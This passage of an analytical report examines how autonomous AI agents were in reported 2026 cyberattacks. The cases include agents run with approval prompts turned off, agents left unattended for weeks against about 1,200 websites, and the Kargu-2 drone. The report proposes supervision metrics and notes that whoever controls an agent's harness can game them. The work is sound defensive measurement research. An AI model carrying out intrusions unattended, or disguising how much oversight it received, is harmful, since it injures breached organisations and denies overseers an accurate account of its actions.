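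The five logs also cover less than the title suggests. Two contain output from a ready-made script that looks for weaknesses on a computer, and the other three contain searches and lists of files. All five record reconnaissance inside the network. Hunt.io and Diachenko write that the logs show much of the attack tooling was not run by hand, but by their description, none of the logs records the use of the tools made for the ministry's databases or mail. Part of the agent's work was also ordinary automation, since the ready-made script ran its own checks once Hermes had started it.

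We can't calculate an AI share from the folder of logs, because it holds only the results of the agent's calls. The share would be 100 per cent however much the operator had done elsewhere.

Hunt.io and Diachenko don't know how the attacker first got in, and they found no evidence that files left the network. Their evidence of autonomy therefore covers only part of the operation between the initial break-in and any theft of files. Thai authorities acknowledged receiving the researchers' warning, but that doesn't confirm the findings.

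The server in the Thai case also held malware with a setting that kept it inactive outside chosen hours, which made detection less likely. Such malware could be active only during office hours even if nobody was at work. This complicates the use of working hours as evidence, as in Anthropic's 2025 case, where lunch breaks and free weekends suggested that people were at their desks.

Hunt.io and Diachenko also searched for other exposed Hermes interfaces and got 5,900 results for the past month. Each result is a recorded event, so one machine may account for several, and many of the machines probably belong to ordinary users of a popular program. As with the Japanese servers, the search shows where the software is running but not what anyone is doing with it.

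### DeepSeek agents with approvals off

Hunt.io describes a separate operation in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*. The operator set up several agents, some with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and others with Alibaba's Qwen, and turned off approval prompts for both. The agents followed a central instruction file that took each target through a fixed order of stages, from reconnaissance to the final report.

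The instruction file is strong evidence of how the operator meant the agents to work. It also shows that a person, or an AI working for one, had set the order of the stages in advance, leaving the agents to decide how to carry out each stage. To find out how often the operator stepped in, an investigator would need the prompts from particular attacks.

### The Spanish data breach

In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a data breach by an AI agent. Constantin (2026), in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*, writes that the agent changed personal data and accessed invoices. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, writes that the agent "allegedly" logged in, discovered a flaw and reached personal data, and that the AEPD was investigating.

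Other headlines were more definite, including *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026). All four articles go back to the same announcement, so they count as one source. Under European law, the organisation responsible for the data reports a breach to the regulator, so the description of the attacker probably came from the affected firm. Receiving such a report does not mean the regulator has confirmed it.

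The alleged sequence runs from login to data access. That leaves open who chose the firm and where the agent got its login details, and a person could have supplied the target and the login details in a single prompt. It would also help to know how anyone determined that an agent was involved. A firm that saw only fast, varied activity on its own systems would have evidence from the second rung of the ladder, which can't rule out a person giving orders.

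### Similar evidence under different labels

CloudSEK, a security company, examined files left by a criminal who had mostly targeted cryptocurrency organisations. It writes that the AI agents ran the whole intrusion "unattended", but also that the operator assigned their tasks over Telegram, a messaging app. Both statements can be true if "unattended" refers only to the time between messages. The files included transcripts of the agents' sessions and a history of typed commands, which are much more useful than code for counting human inputs.

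Cisco's security research arm, Talos, used the more modest term "semi-autonomous" for a group whose AI agents helped with work after a break-in. Talos found a list of about 170,000 target web addresses on the group's server. If a person supplied the list, an analyst could count it as one human decision or as 170,000, depending on whether they count inputs or targets.

SOCRadar, another security company, reached the opposite conclusion from CloudSEK about a different criminal operation. The attackers' control screen listed a "Review" stage between planning and dispatch, and SOCRadar took this to confirm that an operator was in control. But this, too, is evidence of how the system was designed rather than how it ran, and another agent may have done the reviewing.

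### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that attacks by blowing itself up. In 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 with armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

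*New Scientist* and other outlets then reported that drones might have attacked people fully autonomously for the first time. The panel's passage doesn't establish this, because a weapon programmed to attack without a connection can still attack under an operator's control. The panel also mentioned ordinary armed drones alongside the Kargu-2 and didn't specify which weapon attacked whom. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an autonomous attack was quite possible, but that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths from one.

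STM, the manufacturer, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had advertised the drone's image processing and machine learning, so it had reasons both to promote the drone's autonomy and to play it down. Its denial was also about the drone's design, and its meaning depends on what the button does. If pressing it approves a particular target, a person is in the loop for each attack. If it only launches the drone, which then searches for a target, the denial is consistent with what the panel described.

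Neither side published evidence that could have settled the dispute, such as a flight record from the drone showing whether it had a connection and who or what selected the target. The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so whether the drone was in Libya mattered more than how it operated. Security companies similarly study an attacker's server mainly to help defenders recognise the tools, and the material they need for that often can't show who was directing the attack.

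### The cases compared

The ratings below are for the evidence that an AI worked without human direction, not for the evidence that an attack took place.

| Case | Claim | Human role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour credential theft | Agents scanned, stole credentials and fixed errors without an operator | Broke in, assembled the agents and gave them playbooks | Moderate for the stages after the break-in, from Google's own investigators |
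| exploit_agent | Hackers automated finding and exploiting flaws, with nobody in the loop | Built the system; a user had to supply API keys | Strong for design, weak for use |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | AI drove the whole process | Unclear, including who chose the targets | Moderate for automated testing of 19 organisations, weak for the absence of people |
| Thai finance ministry | An agent largely drove the attack, unattended | Turned off approvals, gave instructions and supplied a script | Strong that approvals were off, moderate for reconnaissance, none for entry |
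| DeepSeek and Qwen agents | Agents worked without approval prompts | Configured the agents | Strong for design, weak for use |
| Spanish data breach | An agent logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data | Unknown | Weak, because it rests on a notification under investigation |
| Cryptocurrency thefts (CloudSEK) | Agents ran the whole intrusion unattended | Assigned tasks by Telegram | Moderate for work between messages; the tasking rules out "no human involved" |
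| Kargu-2 in Libya | Weapons could attack without a connection to an operator | Disputed | Moderate for design, weak for use |

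## Which measures capture independence from human supervision?

Most of the 2026 cases leave open how often a person stepped in and how long the agents worked in between. An investigator with a log of those moments can measure supervision directly, without calculating an AI share. Five measures are useful:

| Measure | Formula | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human input rate | human inputs ÷ agent actions × 1,000 | Every prompt, approval and action |
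| Unattended runs | longest and median time between human inputs | The time of every human input |
| Approval of consequential steps | consequential steps a person approved beforehand ÷ all consequential steps | A list of those steps, and the approvals |
| Unaided recovery | errors the agent recovered from without human input ÷ all errors | The actions, their results and the inputs |
| Agents per operator | average number of agents running at once ÷ people directing them | The harness log and the number of people |

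In ordinary programming, the input rate is fairly high. In Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, which is 100 prompts per 1,000 actions, not counting approvals. Novices gave about 200 prompts per 1,000 actions (about five actions per prompt), and experts gave about 83 (about 12 actions per prompt). The experts were probably directing the work just as much, because the study rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their instructions, and an agent can do more on a precise instruction before it needs another.

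The input rate can also easily change while supervision stays the same. If an agent batches 20 commands into each tool call, its input rate can be up to 20 times higher. A very low rate suggests that an attacker can get a lot done with little attention, but it doesn't show when the attacker was paying attention.

### Two operations with ten inputs each

Suppose two agents each work for 20 hours, take 5,000 actions and receive ten human inputs. In operation A, a person gives one input at the start and another every two hours. In operation B, a person gives all ten at equal intervals during the first hour, and the agent then works alone for 19 hours.

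| Measure | Operation A | Operation B |
|---|---|---|
| Human inputs per 1,000 actions | 2 | 2 |
| Longest unattended run | 2 hours | 19 hours |
| Median unattended run | 2 hours | Under 7 minutes |

The input rate can't tell the two apart, and the median is worse than useless here. Nine of the ten runs in B are short, so the median makes B look much more closely supervised than A. One way to fix this is to give long runs more weight:

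time-weighted run = sum of (each run's length squared) ÷ total time

This is the average length of the run in progress at a randomly chosen moment. It is two hours for A and about 18 hours for B.

The stretch after the last human input has to count as a run. In B, that stretch lasted 19 hours and ended when the agent finished. An analyst who counted only the time between two inputs would leave it out and report B's longest run as under seven minutes.

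The longest run is probably the most informative of these figures for assessing risk. If the agent in B starts doing something its operator didn't intend, 19 hours may pass before anyone notices. The operator is also free to start other attacks during those 19 hours.

A real attack in autumn 2026 apparently resembled B. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that a hacker launched agents on 25 September and did no further work while they tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over the next few weeks. The agents breached about 100 companies, using about $5,000 in model fees. If that account is right, the longest unattended run lasted weeks, although a person chose the goal and paid for the models.

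Victims usually can't measure how long an AI ran without human supervision. In October the founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, said that an AI model had been attacking it "non-stop" for 48 hours. That is how long the activity lasted, and the operator may have intervened during that time.

Anyone who controls the harness can also manipulate the length of the longest run. A company could make its product look well supervised by having the agent request a click every hour, which would cut the longest run to an hour even if nobody read anything. To make the agent look independent, it could let the agent sit idle overnight and count that time as part of a run. Analysts should therefore report both the length of the longest run and the number of actions the agent took during it.

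### What the inputs did

Ten clicks on "continue" usually give an agent less direction than one message telling it to attack a different company. A routine approval lets the agent take a step it has already proposed. A correction changes how the agent pursues its goal, and a new goal changes the operation's purpose. If the ten inputs in A were routine approvals and the ten in B were corrections, the person in B shaped the attack more, even though they were absent for most of it.

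Some inputs fit none of these categories, such as answering a question or supplying a password. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use looked at 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code, and used Claude to identify why the work had stopped:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something it didn't know | 32% |
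| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine stops was for approval, while more than a third gave the person a choice. Few interruptions changed the goal, though users could also change it in an ordinary prompt.

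It also matters whether the human or the agent initiated the input. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, so counting only interruptions would have missed much of the human direction. An attacker can tell an agent never to ask questions. That would remove those stops, but the agent might then have to guess when instructions are unclear.

### Consequential steps and errors

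The share of consequential steps that a person approved comes closest to measuring control over the harm. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would include eight irreversible ones, and a person who approved only those eight would have more control over the harm than one who approved the other 992.

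Before looking at the approvals, an analyst has to decide which steps count as consequential. For an intrusion, these might include choosing the victim, breaking in, using stolen passwords on another system, and copying or destroying data. Leaving a step off the list can raise the score, as can one blanket approval for everything the agent does overnight. If the log shows that a person clicked "approve" two seconds after receiving a long report, that approval is poor evidence of supervision.

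Unaided recovery shows whether an attack would continue if its operator walked away. If an agent makes 200 errors, recovers from 188 alone, needs help with four and never recovers from eight, its unaided recovery rate is 94 per cent. But if 150 of those errors were mistyped commands that it corrected immediately, its rate on the other 50 is 76 per cent. The analyst therefore has to define what counts as an error, and a company could inflate the rate by including trivial ones.

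Some errors never appear in the log as errors. In Anthropic's 2025 case, Claude reported passwords that didn't work. An agent that treats a made-up result as real won't try to correct it, so the mistake is left out of the count unless someone checks the results against another record.

No developer seems to have published this measure for agents in ordinary use, but Anthropic's June study suggests that recovery often depends on the person. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 per cent of those with novice users ended in verified success, compared with 15 per cent of those with experts. Verified success means that a model judged the user to have succeeded and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices also abandoned 19 per cent of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users.

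### Agents per operator

The number of agents that one person can direct depends on how much attention each agent needs. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out:

fan-out = 1 ÷ share of the time that each agent needs attention

An agent that needs three minutes of attention per hour takes up 5 per cent of a person's time, so one person could direct up to 20 such agents. In practice the limit is lower because two agents may need help at once.

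The number of agents per operator is a good indicator of how far an attack could spread. Outsiders can rarely observe it, because they may be able to count the machines or sessions in an attack but not the people behind them. Splitting one agent into ten sub-agents also multiplies the ratio by ten without changing how much anyone supervises. The number of separate targets per operator is harder to inflate. When nobody is giving orders, as seems to have been true of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, agents per operator can't be calculated.

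Most people still direct only a few agents at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. It also reports that 26.6 per cent used "skills", which are saved instructions for complex workflows. Saved instructions make input counts harder to interpret, because a person who wrote ten pages of them last month may need to type only one line today.

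### How long agents run in ordinary use

Anthropic's February study is the most detailed public attempt to measure unattended runs. It drew on millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the public API. For Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

The median turn of about 45 seconds barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got much longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests the drop was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

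The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Data from its own staff are consistent with this. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These counts are per session, so they don't show how the rate per 1,000 actions changed.

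A turn is not necessarily unattended. Approvals are not among the events that Anthropic lists as ending a turn, so one turn may contain several, and the user may be watching throughout. Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates text. Anthropic had recently released a mode that generates text 2.5 times faster, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without changing how much Claude did alone.

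Experienced users used automatic approval in more of their sessions but also interrupted more often. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect users learning to change the settings.

On the public API, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex, such as finding unknown software flaws. A model made these judgements, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. The figures could also omit reviews that a customer's staff carry out in another program, where Anthropic can't see them.

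A bigger limitation for investigating attacks is that Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions. It can examine a single tool call but can't measure how long the agent behind it ran, so an attacker who builds a harness on the API is harder to assess than one who uses Claude Code. The data also come from one company, mostly cover software work and end in early 2026.

The June study covered sessions up to April 2026 but excluded non-interactive use, where a program rather than a person starts the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity. Human input is also likely to be lowest in these sessions, so the study's averages probably overstate how closely people supervise Claude Code as a whole.

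OpenAI has since published a different measure, the share of tasks that agents finish without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Because success varies this much by task, the overall rate can rise when staff hand over more easy tasks, even if the agents are no better at working alone. OpenAI also wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and a completion rate doesn't cover those decisions.

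### Disengagements and remote assistance

California measured human intervention in self-driving cars for about a decade before dropping its main measure. Companies testing cars on public roads had to report each year how many miles the cars had driven themselves and how often the self-driving mode had disengaged. Dividing disengagements by miles gives a rate much like human inputs per 1,000 actions.

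According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company had to judge when safety required a takeover. In its first report, which covered the 14 months to November 2015, Google listed 341 disengagements but noted that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. A company with the same cars that reported every cautious takeover would have looked much worse.

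Companies could also improve their rates by testing on easier roads. The rate gave every disengagement the same weight, whatever happened next. In October 2021, a Pony.AI test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The shutdown counted as one disengagement, the same as a driver calmly taking over at a junction.

Companies with permits for commercial service didn't have to report disengagements, so the measure left out the cars that had progressed furthest. Anthropic leaves a similar gap by excluding non-interactive use.

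Driverless cars can still get help from remote staff. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that staff at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. According to Teslarati, he argued that the newspaper's figure counted how often cars started a remote assistance session. Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023) quotes Cruise's own figure for sessions and its explanation that cars often asked for help before they were certain they needed it.

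These figures are compatible. At an average of 10 miles an hour, a session every 4.5 miles is one every 27 minutes. If each session lasted between about 30 and 65 seconds, the car would receive help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Cruise could then accurately describe the car as unassisted at least 96 per cent of the time, even though it received help about twice an hour.

The staffing figures differed even more. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, and that the assistants gave advice on finding a way through but didn't steer. The *New York Times* had reported about 1.5 operations workers per car, which is 22 to 30 times as many people per car, because the newspaper counted a much wider group of staff. An investigator counting the people behind a set of agents also has to choose whether to count only those who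 answer the agents' questions or everyone who keeps the system running.

By the fan-out formula, one assistant could handle 25 to 50 cars if each car needs help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, so Cruise had more assistants than the formula required. But the formula works badly when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

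California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules in April 2026 that ended disengagement reports. It had argued in a release that other metrics would offer "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events". Companies now report total miles, system failures and, for test cars, hard braking. They also report immobilisations, where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. Each immobilisation report includes how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Most of these reports are also compulsory for commercial services.

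The rules also separate remote drivers, who do some of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the car advice or a new goal. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists training and licensing standards for both. The new reports don't include the number of assistance sessions, and a car that gets moving again on an assistant's advice doesn't count as immobilised, so the figures will measure disruption better than they measure how much human help the cars receive.

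### What a time horizon measures

METR's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly says that this is not how long agents can act autonomously, though people often cite it that way.

METR has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times as the measure of difficulty. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

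log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's results. At a 50 per cent chance of success the log-odds are zero, so with natural logarithms the horizon is e^(a ÷ b). The formula does not include the model's own running time. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

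The test also has no operator, so it can't measure how much supervision an agent gets in use. An agent with a one-week horizon may wait for approval every ten minutes, while one with a one-hour horizon can run unattended for a month if somebody gives it enough short tasks. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The attack on 1,200 websites may have been closer to this than to one very long task.

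The horizon measures capability, and it is much easier to observe than how a real attacker supervises an agent, because METR controls the test. Agents can still inflate it by cheating on tasks, so METR's staff check for cheating and rescore suspicious runs.

The horizons have grown very quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. For 80 per cent success, the Mythos Preview horizon is only about 3.1 hours. The 17.4-hour estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours, and METR warned that its tasks at the time were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

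METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models did less well where success depended on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

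The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of a horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

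Horizons in real work also seem to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from inside two companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios depend on converting scores from another capability index, but a large gap is plausible because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

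An attacker may not need a success rate anywhere near 80 or even 50 per cent. The agents that attacked 1,200 websites breached about one company for every 12 sites they tried, at roughly $50 per breach. When failure is that cheap, an attacker has little reason to supervise each attempt and may leave agents alone on tasks well beyond their 50 per cent horizon.

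## What should incident reports record so that autonomy can be compared over time?

A measure such as the longest unattended run can show a trend only if many reports include it and calculate it the same way. Nobody seems to have published such a series. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three of Anthropic's staff, is the nearest thing. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

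### What 832 banned accounts show

The study matched each account's activity to entries in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. ATT&CK lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different points in an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. Under each tactic are techniques for achieving that aim, many of which have narrower sub-techniques. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting into a network, and sending a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. Every entry has a number, so two companies that cite the same number can be sure they mean the same thing. Across the 832 accounts, the study recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, covering all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK it used.

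Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflect threat, which includes the user's intentions and skill. Another 35 depend on how much the model could help with the requested harm and which interface the user had. The last 30 reflect actual or potential impact. Claude grades the user's technical sophistication from their prompts and tool use, and automated safety classifiers supply part of the impact score.

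Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. A user who wrote working malware but hadn't yet attacked anyone could therefore score zero. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead, so such a user still gets a score above zero. The disadvantage is that the score measures how worried a defender should be rather than predicting whether an attack will succeed.

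The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both periods, but the mix of techniques changed. Searching for accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9 per cent more common and automated data theft 6.2 per cent more common, while building attack tools became 12 per cent less common.

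The number of techniques was a poor guide to danger. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, which means it explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in the score. The group behind Anthropic's 2025 case got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's harness, which let Claude chain techniques together and choose what to try next.

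The rise from 33 to 56 per cent does not show that autonomy rose, because no part of the score counts how often a person stepped in. The interface points come closest, since Claude Code and the API score highest for their potential to automate actions. But a criminal who approves every command in Claude Code gets the same interface points as one who leaves it running overnight. The shift towards work inside victims' networks makes greater autonomy more plausible, though a person could have pasted the commands for that work from a chat window one at a time.

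### The gap in ATT&CK

Guru and colleagues found an ATT&CK entry for all 13,873 of their observations. But the catalogue had no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack, decides on the spot where to go next or picks its own targets, and they thought these behaviours made the most dangerous accounts dangerous.

This omission is understandable, because ATT&CK describes what attackers do, and logging in with a stolen password is the same technique whether a person or an agent chose to do it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to attacks by AI agent tools on government bodies and critical infrastructure. It says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that these tools let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but don't change their techniques or the flaws they target. If so, attackers could hand over every decision to an agent and their ATT&CK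 profile would stay the same.

MITRE has since filled part of the gap. Anthropic said in June that the two organisations were discussing how to extend the catalogue. Version 20, released in October, added techniques that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) calls AI-focused and AI-enabled, along with an entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists two kinds of prompt injection (tricking an AI with malicious instructions) among the nine additions. A Japanese summary of the release, 三村's *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (2026), also mentions data theft by AI agents. An analyst can use these entries to record that an AI took part, but not whether a person told it to.

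Guru and colleagues want new categories that cut across the existing tactics and cover agentic and autonomous behaviour. A label like "autonomous orchestration" would probably have the same problem as "no human in the loop", because each analyst would have to decide how much human involvement disqualifies an attack. It would be more useful to attach a note to each technique in an incident, recording whether a person, a model or a script chose it, or whether this is unknown. The catalogue could then stay as it is, and anyone could count the notes.

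### What existing schemes ask

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Only seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, and those cover basics such as what happened and how bad the harm was. The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems does grade autonomy, from systems that only support a person to systems that act without human involvement. But it grades a system as a whole, so one grade would have to cover an attack in which people chose the victim and an agent did everything else.

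The OECD also runs a monitor that collects news about incidents. One entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, is based on Google's research and has labels for the industry, the type of harm and the AI system's task, but not for autonomy. Its AI-written summary mentions "minimal human involvement", but the entry combines credential theft, extortion and attacks on software suppliers, so a reader can't tell which of them the phrase describes.

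The independent AI Incident Database files press articles under each incident. It has 34 reports on Anthropic's 2025 case, but all of them are about one company's findings, so the number of reports doesn't show how well those findings have been confirmed. One report, the Ars Technica article in which researchers doubted the 90 per cent figure, is filed under an incident title that includes the words "Autonomous Cyber Espionage". Some entries in the database also have an autonomy grade from a taxonomy developed at Georgetown University, but a grade based on press coverage can't be more reliable than the coverage.

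The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which it defines by harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report. The code of practice they can follow calls for the chain of events and, as part of the analysis of causes, the inputs that led to the model's harmful output. An honest answer could reveal a lot about who was directing the model. But the code doesn't require developers to report how many human inputs there were or how long the model ran without one, so two developers could both comply and still produce reports that can't be compared.

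California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, makes autonomy part of a legal test. The law's catastrophic risks include a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report harm from such a risk to the state's emergency services office. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A company may therefore have to decide whether supervision was "meaningful" without a standard way to measure it, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

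The best questions are in an order that the US road safety regulator issued in 2021. Companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and must state what kind of system it was and whether its operator was in the vehicle, remote or absent. The 30-second rule means a company can't leave out a crash because the system handed over control at the last moment. It would cover the Pony.AI car that hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down. Incident reports about AI attacks need similar rules. Otherwise, an attack in which the AI worked unattended for nine hours could be recorded as "human-directed" because an operator clicked once before the theft.

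Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, METR proposed a more thorough approach. AI companies would log cases in which agents defy their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or at least review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would establish which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed, and look for causes in training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to release basic facts quickly.

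The proposal is mainly about why an agent misbehaved, so it doesn't include a standard count of human inputs. But complete transcripts and staff interviews are what an investigator needs to make that count. Criminals won't cooperate, so the model's provider would have to supply whatever part of the record it holds for their attacks.

### Why a rising trend may mislead

Even if every report used the same form, reported attacks would not be a representative sample of all attacks. Agents are often conspicuous. Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use agent tools currently trade stealth for speed, and CISA recommends that organisations get better at detecting bursts of high-volume activity. Defenders who follow that advice will find more attacks by agents even if the number of such attacks stays the same.

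Agents' share of known attacks can rise because defenders get better at detecting them, even if their true share stays the same. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks a year and agents run 100 of them. In the first year, defenders detect 30 per cent of the agents' attacks and 10 per cent of the rest, so they know of 30 and 90, and agents account for 25 per cent of known attacks. In the second year, defenders detect 60 per cent of the agents' attacks and still 10 per cent of the rest, so the figure rises to 40 per cent, although the true share is 10 per cent in both years. The share of known attacks can also be too low. Italy's national incident response team has warned that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic when viewed alone, so an agent that acts slowly may be harder to detect than one that acts quickly.

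Publicity also affects how many attacks are reported. In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, all reported within days of one another. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the victims included small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily. News coverage may well prompt others to do the same, and next year's count could then rise even if the number of attacks fell. The reported success rate also changed. The Swiss agency first stated that the agents had got into the victims' systems in every known case, but two days later its director said four out of five. A failed attack may have come to light in between, but the agency didn't explain the change.

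The same agency reported that the number of AI attack tools openly reachable online had nearly doubled since October, but this is a count of tools, not of attacks or victims. Britain's cybersecurity agency wrote of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and CISA wrote of "numerous incidents". Neither phrase gives a number that later researchers could use to measure change. "AI-assisted" is also a much broader category than attacks by agents, and The Hacker News uses both descriptions for the Swiss cases.

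Definitions also change during a series. The largest category in the 832-account study was defence evasion, a tactic that appeared in 84 per cent of accounts. In April 2026, after the study period ended, MITRE split it into two new tactics, stealth and defence impairment. Anyone who repeats the study with the current catalogue would have to reclassify the old observations before comparing the years, and they could do that only if Anthropic had kept its account summaries.

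Finally, a provider sees only what people do with its own models. For example, 300 malicious users might be on Claude in the first half of a year, 100 of them with a medium score or higher. If 120 of the low-risk users then switched to another company's model, the share scoring medium or higher would rise from 33 to 56 per cent without anyone behaving more dangerously. There is no evidence that this explains Anthropic's result, but these data don't rule it out. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to map, and a user who works inside a victim's network probably leaves more detail than one who asks a few questions about malware.

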